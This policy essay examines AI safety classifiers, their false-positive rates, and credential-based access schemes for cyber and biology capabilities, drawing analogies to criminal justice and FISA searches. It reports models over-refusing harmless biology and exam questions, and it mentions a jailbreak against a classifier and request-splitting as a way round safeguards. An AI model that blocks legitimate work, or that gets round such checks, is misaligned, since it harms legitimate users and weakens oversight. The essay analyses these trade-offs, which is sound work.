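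A minor consequence can also become serious when it is repeated. A virologist who is switched to the weaker model in every session has in effect lost the better one, while a historian who is switched once a year loses almost nothing. Counting each fallback as 1 unit and adding them up understates the virologist's loss. The loss also grows as the gap between the two models widens.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

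Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that made this kind of trade-off. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic described this as a far better experience than a refusal.

Test results support that, at least for short questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but only 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Developers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software get the refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves, so the same false positive can be much worse for them.

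Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this the safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to fall outside it. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block requests for ransomware or new exploits and to allow ordinary debugging. It also deliberately blocks a large fraction of requests for low-risk tasks that fall between these, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, even though defenders do such tasks more often than attackers.

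The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic thinks this happened when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, a finding that led to the model's suspension in June 2026. Weaker models could find the same flaws, but Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests.

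Anthropic set the widest safety margin for biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months. In August, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to specify the harmless uses it should allow in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's own testing, the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users can now ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

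Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied greatly between fields. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from around the launch, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the rates are rough, but there is little doubt about the pattern. Other evaluators recorded fallbacks on about 8% of a broad set of tasks and refusals on nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after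 Anthropic stopped hiding some of them from users.

### What Anthropic's figures leave out

The 5% figure covers all flags, whether correct or wrong. If malicious sessions were as rare as in the example above, nearly all the flags would be wrong, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of how rare malicious sessions are.

The company has not given a rate of missed misuse in ordinary use either. The 99% figure covers one technique it already knew about. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. This is evidence that the safeguards are hard to break, but it doesn't show how many malicious requests get through.

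The lack of a published miss rate matters most for the August update. A company can cut fallbacks by making its classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones, which can reduce both wrongful blocking and missed misuse. It can also cut them by raising the threshold for triggering the classifier, which reduces wrongful blocking but misses more misuse. Anthropic says that the classifier got better and that it still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from each method.

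Anthropic also defines false positives differently from the people it blocks. It counts a flag as a false positive only if the content falls outside the topics it means to restrict. By that definition, it is correct to flag a harmless vaccine researcher's virology question and send it to a weaker model. This probably explains why Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, while advising professional biologists not to rely on the model for research. Both statements can be true, but the page gives no numbers for these rates, and even if it did, they would be a poor measure of how many harmless people the safeguards affect.

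### Wrongful convictions

Convicting someone of a crime requires far more certainty than blocking a request with a classifier, yet courts still convict innocent people. In 2006, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of criminal convictions at 0.027%. That figure was the number of known exonerations, in which officials clear a convicted person, divided by the number of all convictions for serious crimes. But nobody re-examines most convictions, so most wrongful ones are never discovered. An AI company would make the same error if it estimated its rate of wrongful blocking by dividing the complaints it had upheld by its total number of sessions.

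Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, looked instead at the one group whose cases get repeated scrutiny. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That figure underestimates the share who were innocent. Many of the prisoners had reached death row only recently, and more than a third had left it with a lesser sentence, usually life in prison, after which lawyers and courts pay much less attention to their cases. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who still were.

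The researchers corrected for this with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. At each point after conviction, they calculated what share of the prisoners still under threat of execution won exoneration, then combined these shares over time. For example, if 1% of the remaining prisoners won exoneration in each of four periods, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, however many others had left in the meantime. The actual result was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%.

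The method assumes that the prisoners who left death row would have had the same chance of exoneration as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, because judges and governors are more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt. The estimate also treats everyone still on death row after 21.4 years as guilty. Some exonerated prisoners may have been guilty, but even if a tenth were, the figure would fall only to 3.7%. "At least 4.1%" therefore seems reasonable for death sentences, though the researchers warn against applying it to other crimes.

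This doesn't prove that juries ignored the standard of proof. With a 91% threshold, up to 9% of convictions can be wrong, so 4.1% is within Blackstone's ratio, although it would shock many people who quote him. The standard also applies to what jurors believe after hearing the evidence, so if a witness lies convincingly, jurors can be 99% sure and still be wrong.

The threshold also doesn't fix the ratio between the two errors. DeKay shows in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions. Suppose 950 of 1,000 defendants are guilty and the evidence against all of them looks the same. A jury that judges the evidence perfectly will be 95% sure of each defendant's guilt and convict everyone, including the 50 who are innocent. If only 850 are guilty, the jury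 will be 85% sure and acquit everyone, including the 850 who are guilty.

Raising the standard of proof can increase the number of false convictions. Kaplow points out that if a higher standard weakens deterrence, people may commit more crimes, and the extra investigations will draw in more innocent people. Something similar could happen with AI if attackers learned that a service rarely blocked anyone.

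A company therefore has to measure its error rates rather than infer them from the threshold it has chosen. False positives are fairly easy to measure, because reviewers can examine a random sample of flagged sessions, although some users' purposes will remain unclear. Misses are much harder to measure. In the example, the first classifier lets through one malicious session among about 960,000, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The company can instead plant test attacks and count how many get through, but this measures only the kinds of attack its testers have thought of.

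## Verifying who may use the most dangerous capabilities

A vaccine designer and a would-be bioterrorist can ask the same question about a virus, but the vaccine designer also has an employer, colleagues and a record of past work, which are much harder to fake than a chat message.

Wybitul proposes an access-control system in which the developer defines categories of risky output, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that users need for each one. When the model starts to answer a question, a classifier judges whether the answer falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. The model still refuses clearly harmful requests from anyone.

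For a first version, Wybitul suggests only two levels. Most requests would need no credential. Requests involving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would need an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. An outside firm would check these credentials. If an answer to an unverified user clearly fell into a risky category, the system would block it and explain which credential was missing. It would let borderline answers through but log them for later review.

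This makes the classifier's task easier, because it has to recognise advanced virology rather than malice. It also makes it harder to evade the classifier by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, since most of them would still be about virology. Wybitul would like to build the classifier into the model by training a small module on the risky material alone, so that the model has to switch the module on whenever it needs that knowledge. Researchers have trained such modules in smaller models, but the method still needs testing in large ones.

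A credential is only indirect evidence of good intentions, so its value depends on how much it changes the odds that a user is an attacker. Suppose 1 in 200 people who ask for a working exploit are attackers, and verification turns away 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. About 1 in 3,800 of the people who pass is then an attacker. If helping an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user, the company should block anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above about 1 in 1,000, which means blocking unverified users and helping verified ones. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000, and even verified users need a further check. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning may explain why a company might open hacking tools to verified users sooner than virology, where misuse could do more harm.

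### OpenAI's scheme, step by step

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels in August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission).

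In November 2026, OpenAI took an individual who wanted Blue through these steps:

1. *Eligibility.* The applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan.
2. *Account security.* The applicant registers two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. Passwords and text-message codes stop working.
3. *Identity.* The applicant proves who they are. In April the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described this check as a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes.
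4. *Review.* OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval.
5. *Use.* The user switches Daybreak on when they need it, and may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.
6. *Continued checks.* OpenAI monitors use. Someone who removes the security key can lose access, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply.

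The second step matters because a verified account is worth stealing. An identity check establishes who opened the account, but a thief with the password could later use the account. The key makes theft much harder, although the owner can lend it to someone.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, access for organisations has three steps: Persona checks the business, OpenAI decides which levels it qualifies for, and the organisation's administrator then turns on access for approved staff or projects.

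OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by access level. When asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but wrote the exploit for a verified one. It refused when the verified user asked it to try the exploit on a live website, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and broke into a test server.

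The gap between Blue and Red is large. In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95%. Blue makes little difference here because it removes only the filters around the model, which is itself trained to refuse. It probably helps far more with everyday defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

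### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes as "hand-selected by Anthropic". They received it through Project Glasswing, which aimed to secure the world's most important software. A week later OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Choosing a few organisations is quick, and Glasswing's members found many flaws, but this approach gives everyone else little idea of how to qualify. Even after the American government lifted an export ban on the later Mythos 5, only approved US organisations could use it, according to ERP Today.

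Access has since become much wider. In October 2026 Anthropic added Mythos models to its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins. It is open to individuals with a paid plan, who must show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for these two tiers, with limits of 75 and 25 approved users respectively. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government.

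A testing firm can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither can show that it registered at least a year ago, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and has a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Red Team Access decisions are taking longer.

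Other requirements depend on the applicant's word. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. A dishonest or careless firm could attest to the same things, so this is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

Both companies are stricter about biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. In August, while Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up access for life scientists, most researchers in biology and chemistry could use only its weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with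 the company. The form in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks institutions to declare whether they have ways for staff to report misconduct and controls against abuse by insiders.

### Licences for dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist, and the supplier sent them. Possessing the bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and required the FBI to check everyone with access.

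| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | US select agent programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | The health or agriculture department, after an FBI check |
| Published criteria | Precise on account security, broad on suitability | A list of evidence for each tier, but meeting it doesn't guarantee approval | The law lists who is barred, and regulations set the laboratory's duties |
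| How long it lasts | No stated term | No stated term | Up to three years, then renewal |
| How someone loses it | Weakened account security, a change of plan or a policy decision | Anthropic can withdraw it at its "sole discretion" if it sees violations | The agencies can suspend or revoke it on grounds set out in regulations |

The pathogen programme has two advantages. First, the law names the groups it bars, including people convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. An applicant may find the second rule unfair, but knows about it beforehand and can challenge it in public. Second, approval expires, so somebody has to review each person again. The AI companies do part of this by adding requirements for existing users. OpenAI, for example, made individuals get a security key by 1 October to keep their access. But a new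 key doesn't show whether its owner has since changed jobs or fallen under suspicion.

Government inspectors also visit registered laboratories, but this hasn't prevented serious mistakes. For about a decade, a registered Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent other laboratories anthrax that it believed it had killed, but some of it was still alive. Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that research on select agents had come to cost two to five times as much per published paper after the new laws, though the surge of biodefence money after 2001 may explain some of the increase. Still, an AI company that copied the whole programme would probably drive away many legitimate researchers, and getting approval in two days matters a lot to a defender who has just discovered a break-in.

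### Approved people who abuse their access

Police officers pass background checks before they can search confidential databases, yet some still use the databases to look up former partners, neighbours and journalists. In 2016, the Associated Press collected disciplinary records from across the United States. It found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which officers or other staff were fired, suspended or resigned after misusing databases, and more than 250 that ended in reprimands or other lesser discipline. These counts include only cases that somebody discovered and recorded, and calculating a rate of misuse would also require the number of people who had access.

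Cameras that read number plates make such abuse easier, because they record where a car has been. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used them to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. In November 2025 state investigators in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton, whom they accused of using number-plate readers to stalk and harass people. Chiefs are particularly hard to oversee, because the person who would normally review an officer's searches works for the chief.

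Such systems usually log who searched, when, for which plate and for what stated reason. The log is useful only if someone independent reads it and checks the reasons, for instance by looking up the case number. If an auditor examines a random 1% of searches and recognises every improper one, the auditor has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.99²²⁸) of catching someone who makes 228 improper searches, but only a 1% chance of catching someone who makes one.

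Two cases at the US National Security Agency show how much routine checks can matter. The agency's inspector general described them in a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley. One employee searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another listened to the phone calls of foreign women for about five years, until one of them, who also worked for the government, reported that she suspected him.

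For AI, a log should record the approved user, the project and the system under test. An auditor could then pick a few penetration tests at random and ask the systems' owners whether they had agreed to them. Automated checks could look for warning signs that random sampling would miss, such as a hospital's security team suddenly writing exploits for a bank's software.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes a similar case for biology, based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Identity checks alone miss someone who gradually moves from legitimate work to misuse, so they need to be combined with monitoring, which can't establish who is responsible by itself. The paper proposes using the vetting that research institutions already do through hiring, training and ethics review, and also screening the model's output and patterns in each user's behaviour.

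Monitoring requires the company to keep records, which many customers don't want. Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention by default, but an organisation with an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic then has much less to audit, so the customer's own logs matter more.

Spot checks are also a poor defence against someone who needs to misuse a capability only once. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before a trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a verification scheme would approve. This is a good reason to keep refusing the most dangerous biology requests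 even from verified users, or to require a second approved person to agree.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

Verification lets a company's employees decide who gets the best tools for defending a computer network. Many defenders need this permission because ordinary safeguards often block their work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. Helton ran into Anthropic's safeguards while asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool.

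Independent researchers lose the most because they can't apply for Daybreak Red, although a few have it as an exception. In OpenAI's August test, models completed 95% of advanced requests with Red and 2% without it. Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a forum thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, someone who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor asked how to apply and learned that only enterprise teams could. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals. Attackers, however, don't need approval to use an open-weight model that is only months behind.

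Foreigners can have the same problem. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and the US government helps decide who gets Anthropic's top tier. A power company outside the United States may therefore need the US government's cooperation to test its own grid with the best available tools, even though it faces many of the same attackers as an American company.

A company may also be deciding what its competitors can use. OpenAI makes Codex Security, a tool that finds and repairs software flaws, and also controls whether other security firms can use its less restricted models. It doesn't seem to have shut them out so far, since it lists Snyk and Semgrep, which sell tools for finding flaws, among its partners. Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest. A weaker model answers requests to Opus 5.5 that involve certain work on building leading AI models. Anthropic points blocked users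 in security and biology to verification programmes, but mentions none for people who build AI. The restriction may have good safety reasons, but it also slows down Anthropic's rivals.

OpenAI anticipated much of this criticism in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wants to rely on clear, objective criteria such as identity checks and to automate the process over time, so that small defenders can qualify as well as large ones. OpenAI is right that the obvious alternatives are worse, since without verification it would have to block every defender or help every attacker. But its criteria aren't all objective. Two reviewers could easily disagree about how much an applicant would strengthen cybersecurity, and a company could use such a vague test to favour a partner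 over a rival. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence leaves less room for this.

Verification also goes wrong for more ordinary reasons. After finding a technical fault in its process, OpenAI withdrew Blue from the affected individuals, including people who relied on the tool for their work. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Wybitul's suggestion that outside firms verify users would help if those firms also judged whether applicants qualified. Persona currently checks identities for OpenAI, but OpenAI decides who qualifies. An independent body could instead certify security testers against a published standard, much as professional bodies already do, and every AI company could accept the certificate. A company could still close the account of someone it caught misusing a model, but turning away a qualified competitor without explanation would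 be harder. The body would have to accept applicants from other countries and charge fees that a lone researcher could afford, or it would exclude many of the same people.

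## Requiring independent permission before a search

An AI company that verifies users and monitors their work has records of who asked its models for what. The police will sometimes need those records to solve a crime, and the obvious safeguard to borrow is the search warrant.

### The parts of a warrant

Suppose again that a detective suspects a chemistry teacher of making explosives at home. In the United States, the detective writes an application for a search warrant and swears that the facts in it are true. A detective who invents evidence therefore risks prosecution, and the teacher's lawyer can check the application later.

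The facts have to establish *probable cause*, so a hunch is not enough. The Supreme Court has described probable cause as a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search, and courts have declined to set a numerical threshold. An anonymous note calling the teacher strange would not meet the standard, but it would probably be met if she had bought chemicals with no classroom use and her neighbours had heard small explosions.

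A *neutral judge* then decides, because a detective who has worked on a case for months is likely to overrate the evidence. The judge must also have no financial interest in the decision. In 1977 the Supreme Court rejected a warrant from a justice of the peace in Georgia who earned $5 for every warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused.

*Particularity* means the warrant names the place to search and the things to look for, which stops officers from rummaging through everything. In 1763 British officials issued a warrant for whoever had written, printed and published a paper attacking the king's speech, without naming anyone, and officers arrested 49 people. A *time limit*, usually 14 days for federal searches, stops the police from keeping a warrant in reserve until the reasons for it are out of date.

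*Limits on keeping irrelevant material* matter most when the police tap a phone or copy a computer, because they will collect a lot that has nothing to do with the crime. Without such limits, the police could search for bomb recipes and keep the teacher's medical records for good. Finally, the police give *notice* by leaving a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took, so that the teacher can challenge the search. A judge can let them delay the notice.

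### FBI searches for Americans

The best numbers on search rules come from a programme that doesn't require a warrant for each search. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved the general procedures once a year.

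Foreign targets sometimes write to Americans, so the agencies collect some Americans' messages too. FBI staff can search their part of the collection for an American's name, email address or phone number if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Many searches did not meet that standard. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, lists improper searches from 2020 and 2021 for protesters, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

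The number of searches then fell sharply. Each year in this table runs from December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans | Main changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None; since 2019 staff had been able to pick a reason from a menu |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches leave out Section 702 data by default; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; staff write reasons in their own words |
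| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties rise for repeated negligence; a lawyer approves every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer approves nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department audits them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI rebuilds a filter whose searches it had not recorded |

Measuring from the 2021 peak exaggerates the fall. Most of that year's increase came from batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. By 2022, the number of searches was 96% below its 2021 level and 86% below its 2020 level.

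The FBI also changed its counting method with the 2022 figures and now counts a search term once, however often staff use it, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The count under the old method fell by about as much, from 3.4 million to roughly 204,000, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, so the change in method doesn't explain the fall.

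The new default setting probably reduced searches the most at first. Until the summer of 2021, a search of the FBI's main databases included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and many users didn't know they were searching it. After the FBI reversed the default, searches of that data dropped so quickly that the surveillance court called the change the "only apparent explanation". But the rule that a lawyer must approve large batches of searches began at about the same time, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits both changes.

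Most of the 90% fall in 2024 came after April, when Congress required approval for individual searches. The FBI allowed only lawyers to give this approval. Staff had to fill in a long form, expected auditors to question them, and talked of "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for mistakes. Nobody has formally analysed how much each of these contributed. In a letter to Congress that The Record made public in *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026), the FBI did not explain the 2025 increase.

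The error rate is more informative than the drop in searches, because several officials worried that staff were now missing threats. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024. In that last year, the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found 68 failures, of which 37 were typing errors and 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgements and did not re-examine the searches.

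A search may pass even if the reason for it was poor. To pass, a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, yet only about 38% of searches for Americans in 2024 and 28% in 2025 returned any Section 702 data, according to the official summary *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). An empty result can be useful if it clears somebody, but these percentages suggest that the lawyers are better at checking whether staff have given an adequate reason than at predicting whether a search will find anything.

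### What the judges did

No judge approved these searches one by one, so the figures are better evidence for default settings, written reasons, lawyers and logs than for warrants. But several of the reforms in the table followed from rulings by the surveillance court, which found in 2018 that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution and in 2021 called the problems "substantial and persistent".

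A rule requiring permission is weak if the system still lets people search without it. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order in one situation, before reading the results of certain searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. It never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several searches that required it. In 2024 Congress banned most searches of this kind, and the FBI's software now stops a user who selects that purpose. Improper searches of this kind have almost disappeared.

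The logs also left out some searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers noticed that a filter in the FBI's main system let users pick out the messages of particular people. Each use was legally a new search, but the system didn't record it or ask for a reason or a lawyer's approval. The lawyers thought most of these searches would have passed the legal test, because each one only narrowed an earlier search, but nobody can check this without records. Goitein (2026), who wants a warrant requirement, told Congress that this gap is an "enormous caveat" to the reported improvement.

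The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later brought back a version that records searches. But the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing press reports of a classified court opinion, describes similar tools still in use at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The totals for both 2024 and 2025 are therefore probably too low. The missing searches probably wouldn't cancel out the fall from 852,894, but they could easily change the comparison between 5,518 and 7,413.

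### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Democrats had opposed renewing it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues under existing court authorisations, which expire on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The surveillance court keeps its oversight until then.

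After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The government had about 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025 and only 606 under individual orders, so it would have to stop most of the collection or find another legal basis for it. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to provide that basis if necessary. Judges would probably scrutinize surveillance under an executive order less than they did under Section 702.

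*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, possibly through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and others are insisting on major reforms, such as requiring a warrant for searches about Americans. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a strong argument for keeping the programme in some form and continuing to collect foreigners' messages, but it is not in itself a reason to let the FBI search for Americans without a warrant.

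### When a judge hears only one side

A warrant requirement helps only if the judge gets accurate information. For an individual order under FISA, an official must swear to facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the judge hears only from the government. The same is true when a judge issues an ordinary search warrant, but the person searched learns of the search, and if she is tried, her lawyer can challenge the application. Most people under FISA surveillance never find out. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information. Most of the 606 targets were foreigners, many of whom will never face an American court, but an innocent American target would probably not learn of the surveillance either.

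The surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, shows how this safeguard can fail. The court approved four applications to monitor him in 2016 and 2017, each signed by a different judge. In December 2019 the inspector general found "fundamental and serious errors" in them, as Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI's surveillance applications* recounts. The applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI didn't tell the court that Page had given another government agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for that agency, and later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

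The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reported errors in all 29, but the FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them. The other 25 all contained errors or statements that the files didn't support. A wider check found that at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications had missing, destroyed or incomplete files. Worthy News' *FBI can’t back up claims in dozens of surveillance applications* also describes this problem.

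Most of the errors in the sample were minor, and the Justice Department later judged only a few of them material. The sample therefore doesn't show that judges often approved surveillance without grounds. It is good evidence of careless record-keeping, though, and it shows that officials swore to applications without checking them properly and that the judges had no practical way to notice.

### Appointing an opposing lawyer

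Since 2015 the surveillance court has had a panel of outside lawyers and experts it can call on in cases that raise new or significant questions. An outsider appointed this way, called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), can argue for privacy against the government. Amici proposed the written reasons in the FBI's search system in 2018. The court discussed the idea approvingly, and the FBI adopted a version the next year. A 2024 law lets the court appoint more than one amicus at a time.

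In the Page case, an opposing lawyer might have asked whether Page had ever helped another agency. But an amicus can't interview the target and relies largely on the government's files, so the altered email might have fooled the lawyer too. The 2024 law partly addresses this problem by requiring applicants to disclose facts that point towards innocence and mandating discipline for officials who deliberately mislead the court.

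Cost is a weak objection to appointing an opposing lawyer whenever the target is an American, since there were only 49 such targets in 2025. Urgent searches could go ahead first and be argued afterwards. The lawyer would also create a record of the objections, which is often missing now. James Boasberg, a judge who has served on the court, said of routine applications, "I'm not writing an opinion explaining, yes, there's probable cause", according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. The court does sometimes refuse applications. In January 2025 it turned down one to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not established probable cause.

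### Police access to chatbot conversations

Searching the teacher's conversations with a chatbot is most like searching her private papers. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and the company may keep the answers for years. But the detective would go to the company for the conversations, and American law has traditionally given weaker protection to information that people hand to a business.

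Courts have been narrowing that exception. A federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails in 2010, and the Supreme Court did the same for phone-location histories in 2018. But the main statute, the Stored Communications Act, dates from 1986 and lets the police obtain some stored material on less than probable cause. Congress wrote it for messages between people and for stored files, so how it applies to a conversation with a chatbot is open to argument. There is little reason to give a question about depression less protection when someone asks a chatbot than when they email a friend.

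A warrant for these conversations should name the account, the dates and the subject. "All conversations" would be the equivalent of every paper in the house. Notice also needs attention, because the police don't have to tell the user when they serve a warrant on the company, and a court can forbid the company to do so. That order should expire, so that the teacher eventually finds out. (None of this covers reports that a company makes unasked.)

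The hardest requests are those that seek to identify a person from the words they used. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, the police obtained a warrant for Google accounts used to search for the address of the house, which led them to the suspects. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether such warrants are generally lawful.

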